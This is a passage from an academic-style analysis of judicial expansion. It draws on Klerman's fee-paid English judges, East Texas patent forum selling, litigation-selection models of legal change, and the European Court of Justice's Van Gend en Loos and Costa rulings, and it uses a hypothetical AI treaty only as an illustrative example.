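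Stone Sweet's own definition of trustee courts has a different weakness. In ordinary law, trustees have a duty to act for somebody else. He writes of a responsibility to "the Peoples of Europe", but none of his three conditions makes judges honour it, so a court could meet all three and use its freedom to enrich its members. He accepts that the size of the zone of discretion does not reveal what judges will do with it. A better way to find out is to change what judges stand to gain and see whether their rulings change.

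### English judges who lived partly on fees

Until Parliament changed how they were paid in 1799, royal judges in England took fees from litigants on top of their salaries. Klerman (2007), in *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law*, cites figures for 1797 from the three main common-law courts, King's Bench, Common Pleas and Exchequer. Fees made up 13 to 19 percent of an ordinary judge's income, and 37 percent of the income of the chief justices of King's Bench and Common Pleas. By 1600 plaintiffs could take nearly any important civil case to whichever of the three courts they liked, so judges who wanted more fees had to please plaintiffs.

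Competition for cases gave English courts a reason to extend their reach. In the Middle Ages, Common Pleas had a monopoly on debt cases, and it cleared a man accused of an oral debt if he could find eleven people to swear he was in the right. From the fifteenth century, King's Bench competed for cases about oral promises by sending them to juries, which were much kinder to creditors. Parliament responded in 1677 by making most of the important kinds of unwritten contract unenforceable.

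Klerman uses a simple game to show that courts might favour plaintiffs even if this left them with less work overall. Two courts share 100 cases a year under a rule that favours defendants, so each gets 50. A rule that favours plaintiffs would cut the total to 60, perhaps because people would take more care to avoid being sued. If only one court adopts that rule, every plaintiff goes there, and it hears 60 cases instead of 50. The other court then has no cases unless it adopts the rule too, so both adopt it and each hears 30.

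A court without a rival would keep the original rule and all 100 cases. Klerman notes that such a court could also maximise its caseload by choosing vague standards, since these cause more disputes than clear rules. This matters for treaties, which often have only one tribunal. A tribunal that earned a fee per case would gain by ruling that two sites form one cluster if they are "sufficiently integrated", because parties would bring more cases over what that phrase means.

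The 1799 law ended fees for all the Exchequer judges and for all but the chief justices in the other two courts, who kept theirs until 1825. The judges who lost fees received raises that more than replaced them, but an extra case no longer earned them anything. Klerman argues that the reform grew out of a general dislike of fee-based offices and had nothing to do with how judges ruled. If fees had led judges to favour plaintiffs, plaintiffs should have won less often after the reform, and Parliament should have passed fewer laws to correct the courts in defendants' favour.

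| What Klerman counted | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Leading cases won by plaintiffs (1600–1798, 1800–1872) | 69% of 302 | 57% of 203 |
| Reported King's Bench cases won by plaintiffs (1798, 1800) | 56% of 100 | 40% of 76 |
| Reported Common Pleas cases won by plaintiffs (1798, 1800) | 54% of 69 | 60% of 73 |
| Tort and contract statutes favouring plaintiffs (1600–1798, 1800–1872) | 41% of 28 | 80% of 10 |

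The leading cases, which Klerman took from three modern works on English law, show a statistically significant fall. The reported cases are less clear, since the two courts moved in opposite directions and the combined change could be due to chance. Klerman suspects that plaintiffs who expected judges to be less generous settled more of their weak claims, so their success rate in the remaining cases may have hardly changed. The statutes changed as he predicted, but only four date from after the reform if those on copyright are excluded. The 1825 reform had no visible effect, perhaps because the chief justice was only one of four judges deciding each case.

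The timing is a bigger problem, because most of the fall in plaintiffs' success came before the judges lost their fees. By Klerman's count, plaintiffs won 78 percent of the leading cases from 1750 to 1774, 54 percent from 1775 to 1798 and 56 percent from 1800 to 1824. He attributes the early drop largely to nine King's Bench cases from 1790 to 1795 that only one of the three works cites. Without those cases the middle figure would be about 66 percent, which helps his argument, but a result that depends so much on nine cases is fragile.

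Adam Smith thought the same rivalry had made English courts quicker and more impartial. *Rivalry and superior dispatch*, an article that revisits his view, describes considerable competition and consent in some areas of law but monopoly in many others. Smith and Klerman disagree about whether fees improved the law, but both think judges responded to the fees.

### Patent cases in East Texas

Judges may compete for cases even when nobody pays them to. In *Forum Selling*, Klerman and Reilly (2016) studied the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, a district with no major city or technology firms. In 2003 the district was not among the country's ten busiest for patent cases, but it received 10 percent of all US patent suits in 2010, 28 percent in 2014 and 44 percent in the first half of 2015. Patent holders could sue almost anywhere the disputed product was sold, so they could choose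 among courts. John Ward, the judge who did most to build up the docket, said he "sought out patent cases" when he joined the court.

The judges attracted patent holders mainly through procedure, which higher courts rarely review. For example, they required parties in patent cases, but not in other cases, to ask permission before requesting summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial. This appealed to patent holders because accused infringers make most of these requests and patent holders win most trials. Between 2000 and mid-2015, summary judgment ended 0.8 percent of patent cases in the district and 3.7 percent elsewhere. Plaintiffs could also, in effect, choose their judge from a drop-down menu when they filed.

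If the court attracted cases through its speed and expertise, as its defenders said, it should have appealed to both sides. Klerman and Reilly tested this by looking at actions in which a company that fears a patent suit sues first and so chooses the court. The district received 15.1 percent of all patent cases but only 2.5 percent of these actions. In 2012 and 2013, companies brought 37 such actions against patent holders with their main offices in the district, where the court clearly had jurisdiction, but filed only two of them there.

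The judges said they wanted interesting work. Klerman and Reilly suggest they may also have wanted prestige, a stronger local economy and personal gain. One hotel manager attributed 90 percent of a month's business to the law firms in a single patent trial. Two judges had sons who practised patent law in the district. Three of the twelve district judges left for private practice in less than four years, whereas about 4 percent of federal judges did so between 1970 and 2009. Klerman and Reilly doubt that the judges foresaw the financial benefits when they began attracting cases, but think those benefits may have given them a reason to continue.

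Because the judges' rewards didn't change, the study can't show which motive mattered most, and some of the procedures predate the patent boom. But it does show how a few judges can draw a large share of a country's disputes. Whether this amounts to more authority depends on the measure, since the court resolved far more cases but could not bind other courts. In 2017 the Supreme Court reduced the number of cases reaching the court by limiting where patent holders could sue American companies.

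### Signals to litigants

The Supreme Court does not need to compete for plaintiffs, but it can choose only among the cases that people bring. In *Answering the Call of the Court* (2007), the political scientist Vanessa Baird finds that when justices signal an interest in a policy area, litigants respond by sponsoring well-prepared cases in it. About four to five years later, the court hears more cases in that area, and these are more politically important and divisive than its other cases. In *Judicial Agenda Setting Through Signaling and Strategic Litigant Responses* (2009), Baird and Jacobi argue that justices shape their agenda this way because litigants weigh the signals when deciding whether to pursue a case.

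A justice might remark in an opinion, for instance, that the court has yet to decide how privacy law applies to cars that record their drivers. A campaign group might then find a sympathetic driver and pay for her appeals. When her case reached the court, it would look like ordinary demand from a citizen with a grievance, even though the justice's remark had prompted it.

*The Impact of Supreme Court Activity on the Judicial Agenda* contrasts this view with the conventional legal view that a decision settles the law and leaves people less to litigate. Both can be true of the same ruling. If a tribunal holds that nightly updates turn two sites into one cluster, but adds that shared datasets "raise a harder question", companies will stop litigating about nightly updates and start litigating about datasets.

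A rising caseload is therefore ambiguous evidence, since the court's own hints may have prompted the cases. A researcher who sees forty cases followed by a bold ruling may attribute the ruling to the cases and miss the remark five years earlier that prompted them. A falling caseload doesn't rule out ambition either, since Klerman's two imaginary courts lost 40 percent of their work by competing for it.

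A more informative test would be whether the new cases cluster in areas the judges had singled out, and whether defendants avoid the court when they can choose, as they did in Texas. But even a clear link between remarks and later cases would not prove that the judges wanted more work. An adjudicator who explains her decision honestly will often reveal her views on neighbouring questions, and lawyers will act on those views whether or not she meant them to.

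### Expansion without personal gain

Most judges have less to gain from a bold ruling than the Texas judges may have had from patent cases. A judge with a fixed salary and a secure post earns the same whether she reads a treaty broadly or narrowly. If self-interest were the main cause of expansion, courts with such judges should rarely remake the law.

English judges kept remaking the common law after they lost their fees. In 1842 they ruled that a person injured by a defective product could not sue the manufacturer unless they had bought it directly from the manufacturer. In 1854 they limited damages for breach of contract to foreseeable losses, despite conflicting precedents. Klerman cites these rulings as signs that the law began to favour defendants after the fees ended. They also show that judges will make major new rules without being paid by the case. If he is right about the fees,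 they may have affected which side the new rules favoured more than whether judges made them.

The self-interest explanation becomes hard to refute if its defenders answer that judges can still gain power and prestige from a famous judgment. Almost any bold ruling will win a judge some admirers, and a cautious one can always be attributed to fear. Alter and Helfer's work on the Andean tribunal also casts doubt on the assumption that judges generally seek power.

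Klerman mentions that even without personal reward, a judge who believes her decisions are just will want to hear as many cases as possible. A judge devoted to a treaty's purpose may likewise read it broadly because she thinks a narrow reading would defeat that purpose. Fixed salaries and secure tenure remove some of the reasons to please litigants or governments, but they protect rather than restrain a judge who expands a treaty because she believes in it.

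## How the choice of cases changes the law when judges want nothing

A judge with no self-interest and no view about a treaty's purpose would have no reason to prefer one reasonable reading to another, so her rulings would favour neither side. The law could still move steadily in one direction, because she does not choose which questions reach her.

Economists developed this idea to explain the common law, the rules that English and American judges have built up case by case. Richard Posner thought these rules were mostly efficient, meaning that they kept total costs low, and he credited the judges. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest, in separate articles, credited the litigants instead, arguing that people challenge wasteful rules more often than efficient ones. In *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law* (2002), Todd Zywicki places their explanation on the "demand" side of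 the production of law.

### Why costly rules return to court

A settlement leaves the law unchanged, so a rule can change only if someone refuses to settle. In his survey of the field, *Judge Made Law* (1998), Rubin explains that in his 1977 model, parties refuse to settle because of how they expect the rule to affect them in later disputes.

Suppose a mill floods a farm and causes $1,000 of damage. The current rule makes the mill pay, but a judge is as likely to overturn the rule as to uphold it, and a trial costs each side $100. If the rule stays in place, it will cost the mill another $1,000 in future years but save the farm only $400, because the farm could protect itself with a cheap ditch.

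At trial, the mill expects to pay $500 in damages and $100 in costs, but it has an even chance of escaping the rule, and that chance is worth $500 to it. It will therefore pay at most $100 to settle. The farm expects $500 in damages, less $100 in costs and $200 for the risk of losing the rule, so it will accept no less than $200, and the case goes to court.

Now suppose the rule is a good one that will cost the mill $400 and save the farm $1,000. The mill will pay up to $400 to settle, while the farm would rather drop its claim than risk losing the rule. They settle, and the rule survives. If most disputes are like these two, a judge who decides by tossing a coin will gradually remove wasteful rules, even without knowing which ones they are.

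Rubin's model only works if the parties expect to have similar disputes again. Otherwise, as Miceli (2008) points out in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, every case would settle and the law would never change. Priest's model avoids this problem by assuming that the two sides disagree about who will win. If a plaintiff puts her chances at 60 percent and the defendant puts them at 40 percent, their estimates of what the claim is worth differ by a fifth of the amount at stake. On a $500 claim that is $100, less than the $200 they would save by avoiding a trial, so they settle. On a $2,000 claim it is $400, so they go to court. Priest argues that wasteful rules cause larger losses, which lead to larger claims and more trials.

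However, larger losses don't guarantee more trials. Miceli compares strict liability, under which whoever causes an accident pays for it, with no liability, under which the victim bears the loss. Strict liability makes people more careful, which reduces accidents, but it also makes victims less willing to settle because they are more likely to win.

For example, suppose losses are spread evenly between zero and $100,000 and a trial costs each side $7,500. Judges sometimes depart from the existing rule, so victims win 75 percent of trials under strict liability and 25 percent under no liability. The defendant in Miceli's model cannot observe the victim's loss and does best by offering every victim $7,500. Under strict liability, only victims who lost $20,000 or less accept, and 80 percent of accidents lead to a trial. Under no liability, victims who lost up to $60,000 accept, and 40 percent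 of accidents lead to a trial. The no-liability rule would therefore have to cause more than twice as many accidents as strict liability before people challenged it more often.

### A tribunal that tosses a coin

The argument works whenever people challenge one kind of rule more often than another, even if neither kind is more efficient. Under a treaty, the two kinds might be narrow and broad readings of its clauses.

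A hypothetical treaty has 1,000 open clauses, all of which officials read narrowly at first. Each year, litigants challenge 20 percent of the narrow readings and 5 percent of the broad ones. The tribunal decides every case by coin toss, and officials follow its latest ruling on each clause. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real court.

In the first year, the tribunal hears 200 cases and adopts a broad reading in 100 of them. In the second, it hears challenges to 180 of the 900 remaining narrow readings and 5 of the 100 broad ones. On average, 90 readings become broad and 2 or 3 become narrow again. About 39 percent of the clauses have a broad reading after five years, and about 59 percent after ten.

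The share of clauses with a broad reading stops rising at 80 percent. At that point, litigants challenge 40 of the 200 narrow readings and 40 of the 800 broad ones each year, and coin flips reverse 20 of each. The long-run share is the challenge rate for narrow readings divided by the sum of the two challenge rates, or 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05). If the rates were reversed, 20 percent of the clauses would end up with a broad reading.

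The tribunal rules broadly in half its cases throughout. A government that checked the tribunal's rulings for bias would find none, although four-fifths of the clauses would eventually constrain governments more than they did at the start.

Litigants' preferences explain only part of the increase. If litigants challenged narrow and broad readings equally often, the share of broad readings would still rise from zero to 50 percent, because at first there are no broad readings to overturn. Random rulings will therefore expand any treaty that starts with narrow readings, as long as people keep bringing cases. The share rises further, from 50 to 80 percent, because litigants challenge narrow readings more often than broad ones.

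### Adding the judge's leaning

Most judges are not as indifferent as a coin. Let *q* be the chance that the tribunal rules broadly, whichever reading is in force. The share of broad readings stops changing when as many clauses become broad each year as become narrow, which gives:

long-run odds of a broad reading = (narrow-clause litigation rate / broad-clause litigation rate) × *q*/(1 − *q*)

This has the same form as Miceli's result for the two accident rules. With the rates of 20 and 5 percent, the first term is 4. If *q* is 0.7, the odds are 4 × 0.7/0.3, or about 9.3 to 1, and about 90 percent of clauses end up with a broad reading. If *q* is 0.2, the odds are 4 × 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 1, and half end up with a broad reading.

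| Chance of a broad ruling (*q*) | 20% of narrow and 5% of broad readings challenged | Equal rates | 5% of narrow and 20% of broad readings challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 70% | 37% |

A tribunal that rejects broad readings four times out of five can still end up with them in half its clauses if litigants keep challenging narrow readings. But a tribunal that favours broad readings may adopt relatively few if most of its cases come from litigants who want to overturn them. The result depends on both demand and ambition, unless the tribunal always rules the same way.

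An outsider also can't tell from the end point alone whether the litigants or the judges were responsible. A coin-tossing tribunal with a lopsided caseload and a tribunal with a balanced caseload that rules broadly 80 percent of the time both end up with broad readings in 80 percent of clauses. Within the model, an outsider could tell them apart by counting rulings, since the coin-tossing tribunal rules broadly in only half its cases. This is harder with real disputes because so many of them settle.

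### Disputes that never reach a ruling

People tend to settle disputes that have an obvious answer, so the ones that reach judgment are mostly close calls. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) developed this argument. If both sides have similar stakes and estimate their chances about equally well, plaintiffs should win roughly half of the cases that go to trial, whatever the legal standard.

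Suppose a tribunal under the AI treaty counts two sites as one cluster if they exchange updates at least once a week. A company that exchanges them hourly will probably concede, and nobody will sue one that exchanges them once a year. The disputes that go to trial will involve gaps of about six to eight days, and each side will win about half of them. If the tribunal then extends the rule to monthly updates, the contested gaps will be around thirty days, and each side will still win about half, even though the law has become much broader.

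An even record of wins and losses is therefore no evidence that a tribunal is neutral, and an uneven one may reflect unequal stakes or information rather than bias. GATT panels, for instance, ruled mostly for complainants in the 1980s, perhaps partly because some governments defended hopeless cases to show voters at home that they had tried.

Priest and Klein's argument also weakens the claim that wasteful rules keep returning to court. If a rule is wasteful but perfectly clear, both sides can predict the outcome and will usually settle. Litigation should change rules most when their meaning or survival is in doubt. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), a comparison of published and unpublished employment discrimination cases, notes that the cases people appeal are not a random sample of all disputes either.

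The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield raised a different objection in 1992. Existing rules influence what people do, and therefore which disputes judges see. According to Rubin's survey, she concluded that judges could not move the law towards efficiency even if they wanted to, because the cases before them were a biased sample.

Suppose 100 companies want to link distant computing sites, 90 of them for harmless work such as weather forecasting and 10 to evade the treaty. A broad reading of the cluster clause deters 80 of the harmless companies but none of the evaders. If the tribunal hears a case about every company that remains, half its cases will involve evasion, although only a tenth of the original companies meant to evade the treaty. The tribunal may conclude that the broad reading is badly needed, partly because that reading has kept most of the harmless companies out of court.

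Schauer suggests in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that a particular case may distort a judge's view more than it informs it. He is questioning the usual reason lawyers prefer to make rules in real disputes, which is that the facts show what is at stake. So the tribunal in this example could decide each dispute sensibly and still adopt a poor rule for companies it never sees.

### What the formula leaves out

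The odds formula has no term for precedent. Miceli finds that precedent changes how fast the law moves but not where it ends up, a result he first derived from a simpler model in *Legal Change* (2009). Suppose the coin-tossing tribunal keeps the existing reading in four out of five cases where it would otherwise have changed the reading. The share of broad readings would still approach 80 percent, but it would be about 10 percent after five years instead of 39, and would take about 26 years to reach 39 percent.

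This is true only if precedent protects both readings equally. If a tribunal reopened narrow readings but treated each broad one as settled, all the clauses would eventually be read broadly, even if the tribunal ruled broadly only one time in ten. At the original rate of litigation, half would be read broadly after about 34 years.

Litigation can also strengthen a rule without changing it. In their response to the 1977 articles, William Landes and Richard Posner argued that a failed challenge makes a precedent harder to overturn. A litigant who dislikes a rule may therefore decide not to risk a challenge, which greatly weakens the pressure against bad rules.

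Governments can reverse a tribunal's readings by amending the treaty. If amendments undid another 5 percent of the broad readings each year, their long-run share in the coin-toss example would fall from 80 to about 57 percent. Governments can also withdraw from the treaty or disable the tribunal, as the United States did to the WTO's Appellate Body. The readings might then stay as they were, or people might stop following them.

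The formula also treats the litigation rates and the tribunal's leaning as separate. In practice, each can affect the other, since a judge may encourage the cases she wants to decide, and a government that keeps losing may start challenging the broad readings it used to tolerate. The clauses also differ in importance, so a tribunal that read 800 minor clauses broadly could have less influence than one that broadened a single clause on inspections.

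A study of real rulings gives the theory mixed support. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) traced 461 decisions by American state appeal courts in construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. The decisions concerned the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from suing for negligence when they have lost only money. The law did not settle and developed differently in different states, which counts against the idea that litigation reliably leads courts to the efficient rule.

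The coin-toss model fits this evidence better than the efficiency claim does. It predicts that individual rules will keep changing and that only their overall proportions will settle, perhaps over many decades if precedent is strong. Niblett and colleagues also found that plaintiffs' choice of legal claims influenced how the law developed, as a demand account would predict. But the coin-toss model is hard to refute because it is compatible with so many different paths.

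### Who brings the cases

The coin-toss example assumes that litigants challenge narrow readings more often than broad ones. The legal scholar Marc Galanter offered one explanation for such imbalances in his 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. He distinguished "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", who have many similar cases and care about the rules as well as the money.

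An accident victim might sue once in her life, while the insurer handles thousands of claims. The insurer can pay generously to settle with a sympathetic victim whose case might set a bad precedent for it, and go to court against one whose story is weak. This means the rules that favour the insurer are rarely at risk, while it can keep challenging the rules it dislikes. Even if the judge has no preference, the insurer's choices determine which rules she gets a chance to change.

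A repeat player can also choose the order of its cases. The legal theorist Lewis Kornhauser showed that when courts follow precedent, the law usually depends on the order in which disputes arrive. A group that wants the AI treaty to cover sites with a shared dataset might therefore bring easier cases about regular updates first, so that covering those sites looks like a small step beyond earlier rulings.

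The favoured rule need not be efficient. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1982 that the law could come to favour whichever side could most easily organise and pay for litigation. Rubin's *Common Law and Statute Law* (1982) accepted much of this and argued that interest groups can use courts as well as legislatures to get the rules they want. Rubin suggested that the older common law looked efficient because it developed when such groups were expensive to organise. In later work with Martin Bailey, he attributed the shape of modern American accident law to plaintiffs' lawyers, whose interest in the rules outlasts any one client's case.

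Governments are the most obvious repeat players under many treaties. They are often the defendants, and they generally want to keep their freedom of action. If they settle the cases most likely to produce broad readings and spend their money attacking existing broad readings, the cases that judges decide will favour narrow readings. Litigant demand can therefore limit an adjudicator's authority as well as expand it, depending on who can afford to keep litigating.

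Ordinary people can compete with repeat players in court if somebody organises and funds their cases. In *The Rights Revolution* (1998), the political scientist Charles Epp uses the term "support structure" for the rights organisations, committed lawyers and sources of money, including government legal aid, that make this possible. He compared the United States, Canada, Britain and India to find out why some high courts began to hear many more cases about individual rights.

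India is the most useful comparison. It had a constitutional bill of rights, and from the late 1970s several of its Supreme Court judges were eager to hear rights cases and made them easier to bring. Epp still did not find sustained growth in such cases, and he blamed a weak support structure. In Canada, by contrast, the growth began before the country adopted its Charter of Rights in 1982, as advocacy groups and public funding for litigation expanded.

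The four countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to settle the matter. Courts may also influence support structures, since donors are more likely to fund cases that judges seem willing to hear. Epp's evidence is stronger on which subjects courts take up than on how they rule. He shows how money and organisation can change the rate at which people challenge a rule, but *q* in the odds formula still depends on the judges.

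### A tribunal that serves both governments

A coin is a poor model of an adjudicator that has a job but no interests of its own, because governments would be unlikely to pay for a tribunal that ruled at random. In *The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements* (2011), Maggi and Staiger study a tribunal that governments might want instead. It tries to choose whatever is best for the governments taken together, but has imperfect information about their circumstances.

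The governments can write a rigid rule into their agreement, use vague words or leave a subject out. They can then tell the tribunal to enforce only what is clear, or allow it to interpret vague terms, fill gaps or grant exceptions to rigid rules. Maggi and Staiger note that most WTO disputes seem to involve vague or missing terms, although economists usually treat disputes as problems of enforcement.

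Whether gap-filling is worthwhile depends largely on how accurate the tribunal is. In an invented example, two countries expect 100 surges in steel imports. Free trade would be better for the two countries combined in 60 of them, and a temporary tariff would be better in the other 40. Each wrong choice costs the countries a combined $10 million, and each lawsuit costs $1 million.

| Arrangement | Wrong choices | Total cost |
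|---|---|---|
| The treaty bans every tariff | 40 | $400 million |
| The importing country decides, and always imposes a tariff | 60 | $600 million |
| A tribunal decides every case and is right 90% of the time | 10 | $200 million |
| A tribunal decides every case and is right 65% of the time | 35 | $450 million |

The tribunal does better than the ban only if it is right more than 70 percent of the time. If it is right less often, the governments would be wiser to write the rigid rule and forbid the tribunal to make exceptions, even though they know the rule will sometimes be wrong. If it is right more often, they would want the tribunal to fill the gap, and they would have chosen its wider authority.

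A tribunal like this might have great influence but hear few cases. If the importing country expects to lose any case over an unjustified tariff, it may not impose one. The exporting country has little reason to challenge a tariff that the tribunal is likely to uphold.

The tribunal's caseload could still be biased. An exporting country complains when it faces a tariff, but nobody brings a case when an importing country needlessly keeps its market open. Governments also sue for their own benefit, even if the tribunal considers everyone's. *Trade Disputes and Settlement* (Maggi and Staiger 2018) adds bargaining, so governments may settle before a ruling or replace it with a different deal afterwards. A ruling may then affect what one government gives the other in a deal more than it affects the policy that follows.

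Maggi and Staiger also ask whether rulings should set precedent. If later steel disputes resemble the earlier ones, precedent saves the cost of litigating them again. But if ruling for free trade in one emergency forces the tribunal to do the same in all the others, precedent creates the rigid ban that the governments had tried to avoid.

Experience might make such a tribunal more accurate. In *Learning by Ruling and Trade Disputes*, Maggi and Staiger model a court that learns from its own rulings, and they find that the model's predictions are consistent with data on WTO disputes. In the steel example, a tribunal that improved from 65 to 75 percent accuracy would go from worse than the ban to better than it. It would get that experience only if the governments let it decide cases while it was still worse than the ban.

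## The European Court of Justice: who drove its expansion

Social scientists have written more about the European Court of Justice than about any other court except the US Supreme Court, according to Stone Sweet. They largely agree on what happened. In the 1960s the court announced two doctrines that let private parties use the Treaty of Rome against their own governments. The number of cases then grew enormously, and governments found themselves bound in ways they had argued against. Scholars disagree about whether the people who brought the cases, the judges who decided them, or the European Commission was responsible. The Commission, the Community's executive, can sue governments and advise the court in other people's cases.

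### A customs bill and an electricity bill

In September 1960, the Dutch transport firm Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical used in glue from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged a duty of 8 percent. The firm said the duty had been 3 percent when the treaty took effect, and Article 12 barred members from raising duties on trade with one another. A Dutch tariff tribunal asked the European court whether a private firm could rely on Article 12. Treaties normally create obligations between states, so the German government would usually have brought the complaint.

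Three of the six member states, Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, argued in Van Gend en Loos that a firm could not enforce the treaty in a national court. Stone Sweet recounts that they had expressly chosen not to provide for such claims when they made the treaty. The treaty already allowed the Commission or another member state to sue a government that broke it. The Commission nevertheless supported the firm's reading, and the court adopted it in February 1963.

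*National courts and the European Court of Justice* (Tridimas and Tridimas, 2004) defines the resulting doctrine, direct effect, as the capacity of Community law to give individuals enforceable rights without any national law to implement it. The 1963 ruling applied only to Article 12. Later rulings extended the doctrine to other articles and to directives, Community laws that set a goal and let each government choose how to meet it.

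The second case began when Flaminio Costa, a lawyer in Milan, refused to pay an electricity bill of less than 2,000 lire (about three dollars) from ENEL, Italy's new state utility. He owned shares in a power company that Italy had nationalised in 1962, and he argued that the nationalisation law broke the treaty. A small-claims judge referred the question to the European court. The Italian government called the reference "absolutely inadmissible" because an Italian judge had to apply Italian law, and Italy's Constitutional Court had ruled a few months earlier that a later statute prevails over the treaty. In July 1964 the European court ruled that Community law takes precedence over any national law that conflicts with it, a doctrine known as supremacy or primacy.

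Litigants need both doctrines. With direct effect alone, an importer could cite the treaty against an unlawful tax only until her parliament passed a new statute imposing the same tax. Supremacy would make the treaty outrank that statute, but without direct effect she would have no right to raise the point in court. With both, she can refuse to pay the tax and defend herself with European law, or bring her own challenge to the statute.

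Both doctrines look like expansive interpretation. The treaty had no supremacy clause, and Stone Sweet writes that the court "in effect" rewrote the treaty. The evidence about the drafters' intentions is a little weaker than it seems, because governments have a reason to remember their intentions in whatever way helps their case. But nobody has found evidence that the six governments agreed in 1957 that a private importer could get a customs law overruled.

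The judges also knew that direct effect would bring them work. When the governments argued that the Commission's power to sue made private claims unnecessary, the court replied that individuals protecting their own rights would add effective supervision to the Commission's. Much of the later demand therefore depended on a choice the court made when it had very few cases, just as the French Constitutional Council's growth depended on its 1971 ruling.

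### The people behind the first cases

Historians who have worked in the archives doubt that these disputes were simply a firm and a shareholder seeking redress. Morten Rasmussen traces the Commission's position in Van Gend en Loos to its Legal Service under Michel Gaudet, who wanted the court to treat the treaty almost as a constitution. Gaudet also encouraged associations of pro-integration lawyers, which formed an international federation, FIDE, in 1961. Members of the Dutch association had studied which treaty articles private parties might invoke, and a lawyer from that circle represented the firm.

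Antoine Vauchez, a political sociologist, adds that the 1963 judgment was guardedly worded and did not look obviously revolutionary at the time. Officials, professors and judges from the same small network then spent years explaining why it was a founding decision, and their explanation became the standard one.

This history supports the demand account in one way, because Commission officials and campaigning lawyers count as part of litigant demand. But trade was only one source of that demand. People with a view about what Europe should become also looked for disputes that would let the court endorse that view.

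Some of the judges held similar views. The court does not publish votes or dissents, but Rasmussen's research suggests that the judges in Van Gend en Loos split four to three, with Robert Lecourt and Alberto Trabucchi, who had both joined in 1962, in the majority. If so, the same firm with the same lawyers might have lost two years earlier, a difference that litigants alone cannot explain.

The court began work in the 1950s as the court of the European Coal and Steel Community, an earlier organisation of the same six states. According to research by Karen Alter, summarised by Stone Sweet, it did little in its first decade beyond checking that the organisation's executive acted lawfully. Alter argues that nobody pushed the judges further because governments, firms and unions did not seriously want an integrated market in coal and steel. This is close to what the demand account predicts, although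 other scholars think the rulings of the 1950s laid the foundations of the later doctrines.

Another 1963 ruling, Plaumann, suggests that the judges wanted to strengthen the Community. In it, the court adopted strict limits on when private parties could challenge acts of the Community's own institutions. Stone Sweet notes that these limits still restrict litigation in the public interest. The aim of strengthening the Community would explain why the court discouraged private claims against the Commission in the same year that it welcomed them against governments. A court that simply wanted more cases, or more power over everybody, would have had little reason to do both. The treaty's text also explains part of the difference, because it allowed private parties to challenge Community acts only if those acts were of "direct and individual concern" to them.

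### Trade and references

Tridimas and Tridimas found that references from national courts grew by an average of 16.3 percent a year between 1961 and 1998. In *Constructing a Supranational Constitution* (1998), Stone Sweet and Brunell made the best-known attempt to explain this growth statistically. They applied Stone Sweet's general model to Europe, arguing that cross-border trade leads to disputes and that the rulings encourage both more trade and more common rules.

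Stone Sweet and Brunell measured cross-border activity by trade between members, dispute settlement by the number of preliminary references, and rule-making by the amount of Community legislation. They used trade as a proxy because they lacked complete figures for investment and other cross-border activity. Their companion paper, *The European Court and the National Courts*, covers nearly 3,000 references from 1961 to 1995 and reports how well different variables account for the number of references.

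| What they compared | Explanatory variables | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly averages for each country | Trade with other members | 92% |
| Yearly averages for each country | Size of the economy | 63% |
| Yearly averages for each country | Public support for the court | 4% |
| Yearly averages for each country | Population | 3% |
| Community totals for each year | Trade, and whether the year is after 1969 | 91% |
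| Community totals for each year | Trade, the 1969 divide and legislation | 92% |
| Each country in each year | Trade | 73% |
| Each country in each year | Trade, and whether the year is after 1969 | 77% |

The equation for the country averages is:

references per year = 0.21 + 0.0002247 × trade

Trade seems to be measured in millions of ecu, the Community's accounting currency before the euro, since no other unit gives sensible numbers. A country that traded 50 billion ecu a year with other members would then send about 11 references, and one that traded 100 billion would send about 23.

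The fit is impressive, but it rests on eleven points, one for each country, with Belgium and Luxembourg combined. Germany traded the most and sent the most references, averaging about 32 a year up to 1998, while France came second with 16. With so few points, Germany is far enough from the rest to have a lot of influence over the line.

The last two rows of the table use 246 observations and compare each country mainly with itself at other times. In these rows, 100 billion ecu of extra trade goes with about 10 more references a year, less than half the increase implied by the country averages. Some of the gap between Germany and Ireland must therefore come from lasting differences other than trade.

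The 1969 divide matters more for the argument about judges. In the same model, each country sent about 7.6 more references a year after 1969, holding trade constant. Stone Sweet and Brunell chose that year because the treaty required members to remove their trade restrictions by the end of 1969, and because the court was establishing direct effect and supremacy around the same time. The increase thus combines the effects of governments' treaty commitments and the court's new doctrines, which the model cannot separate. The companion paper says it would be "all but impossible" to explain the growth in references without the court's innovative rulings.

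Trade also explains less about the newer subjects. In the early 1970s more than half of all references concerned agriculture or the free movement of goods, but by the early 1990s these made up 27 percent. British judges sent more references about equal treatment of men and women each year than judges in any other country, while Conservative governments were blocking new Community laws on the subject. Stone Sweet and Brunell think this was because British women had better support from trade unions and the Equal Opportunities Commission, a public body. They doubt that British employers were the worst in Europe. Epp found the same kind of support structure behind rights cases in Canada. The British references are good evidence that organised demand affects which questions reach a court.

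### Whether trade or law came first

Two series that both rise for thirty years will be correlated even if they are unrelated. The number of televisions in Europe, for example, would probably predict the number of preliminary references fairly well. Stone Sweet and Brunell acknowledge in a footnote that their figures for trade and references contain strong trends and need special treatment, and say they dealt with this in the 1998 study. Comparing countries as well as years also helps, since the number of televisions would be a worse explanation for why Germany sent more references than Italy.

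A harder problem is that litigation may cause trade. In 1979 the court ruled in Cassis de Dijon that Germany could not keep out a French liqueur for containing too little alcohol. After the ruling, importers could bring in other drinks that German rules had excluded. A researcher who saw trade and lawsuits rising together might conclude that trade had led to the lawsuits, when some of the trade existed only because of an earlier lawsuit.

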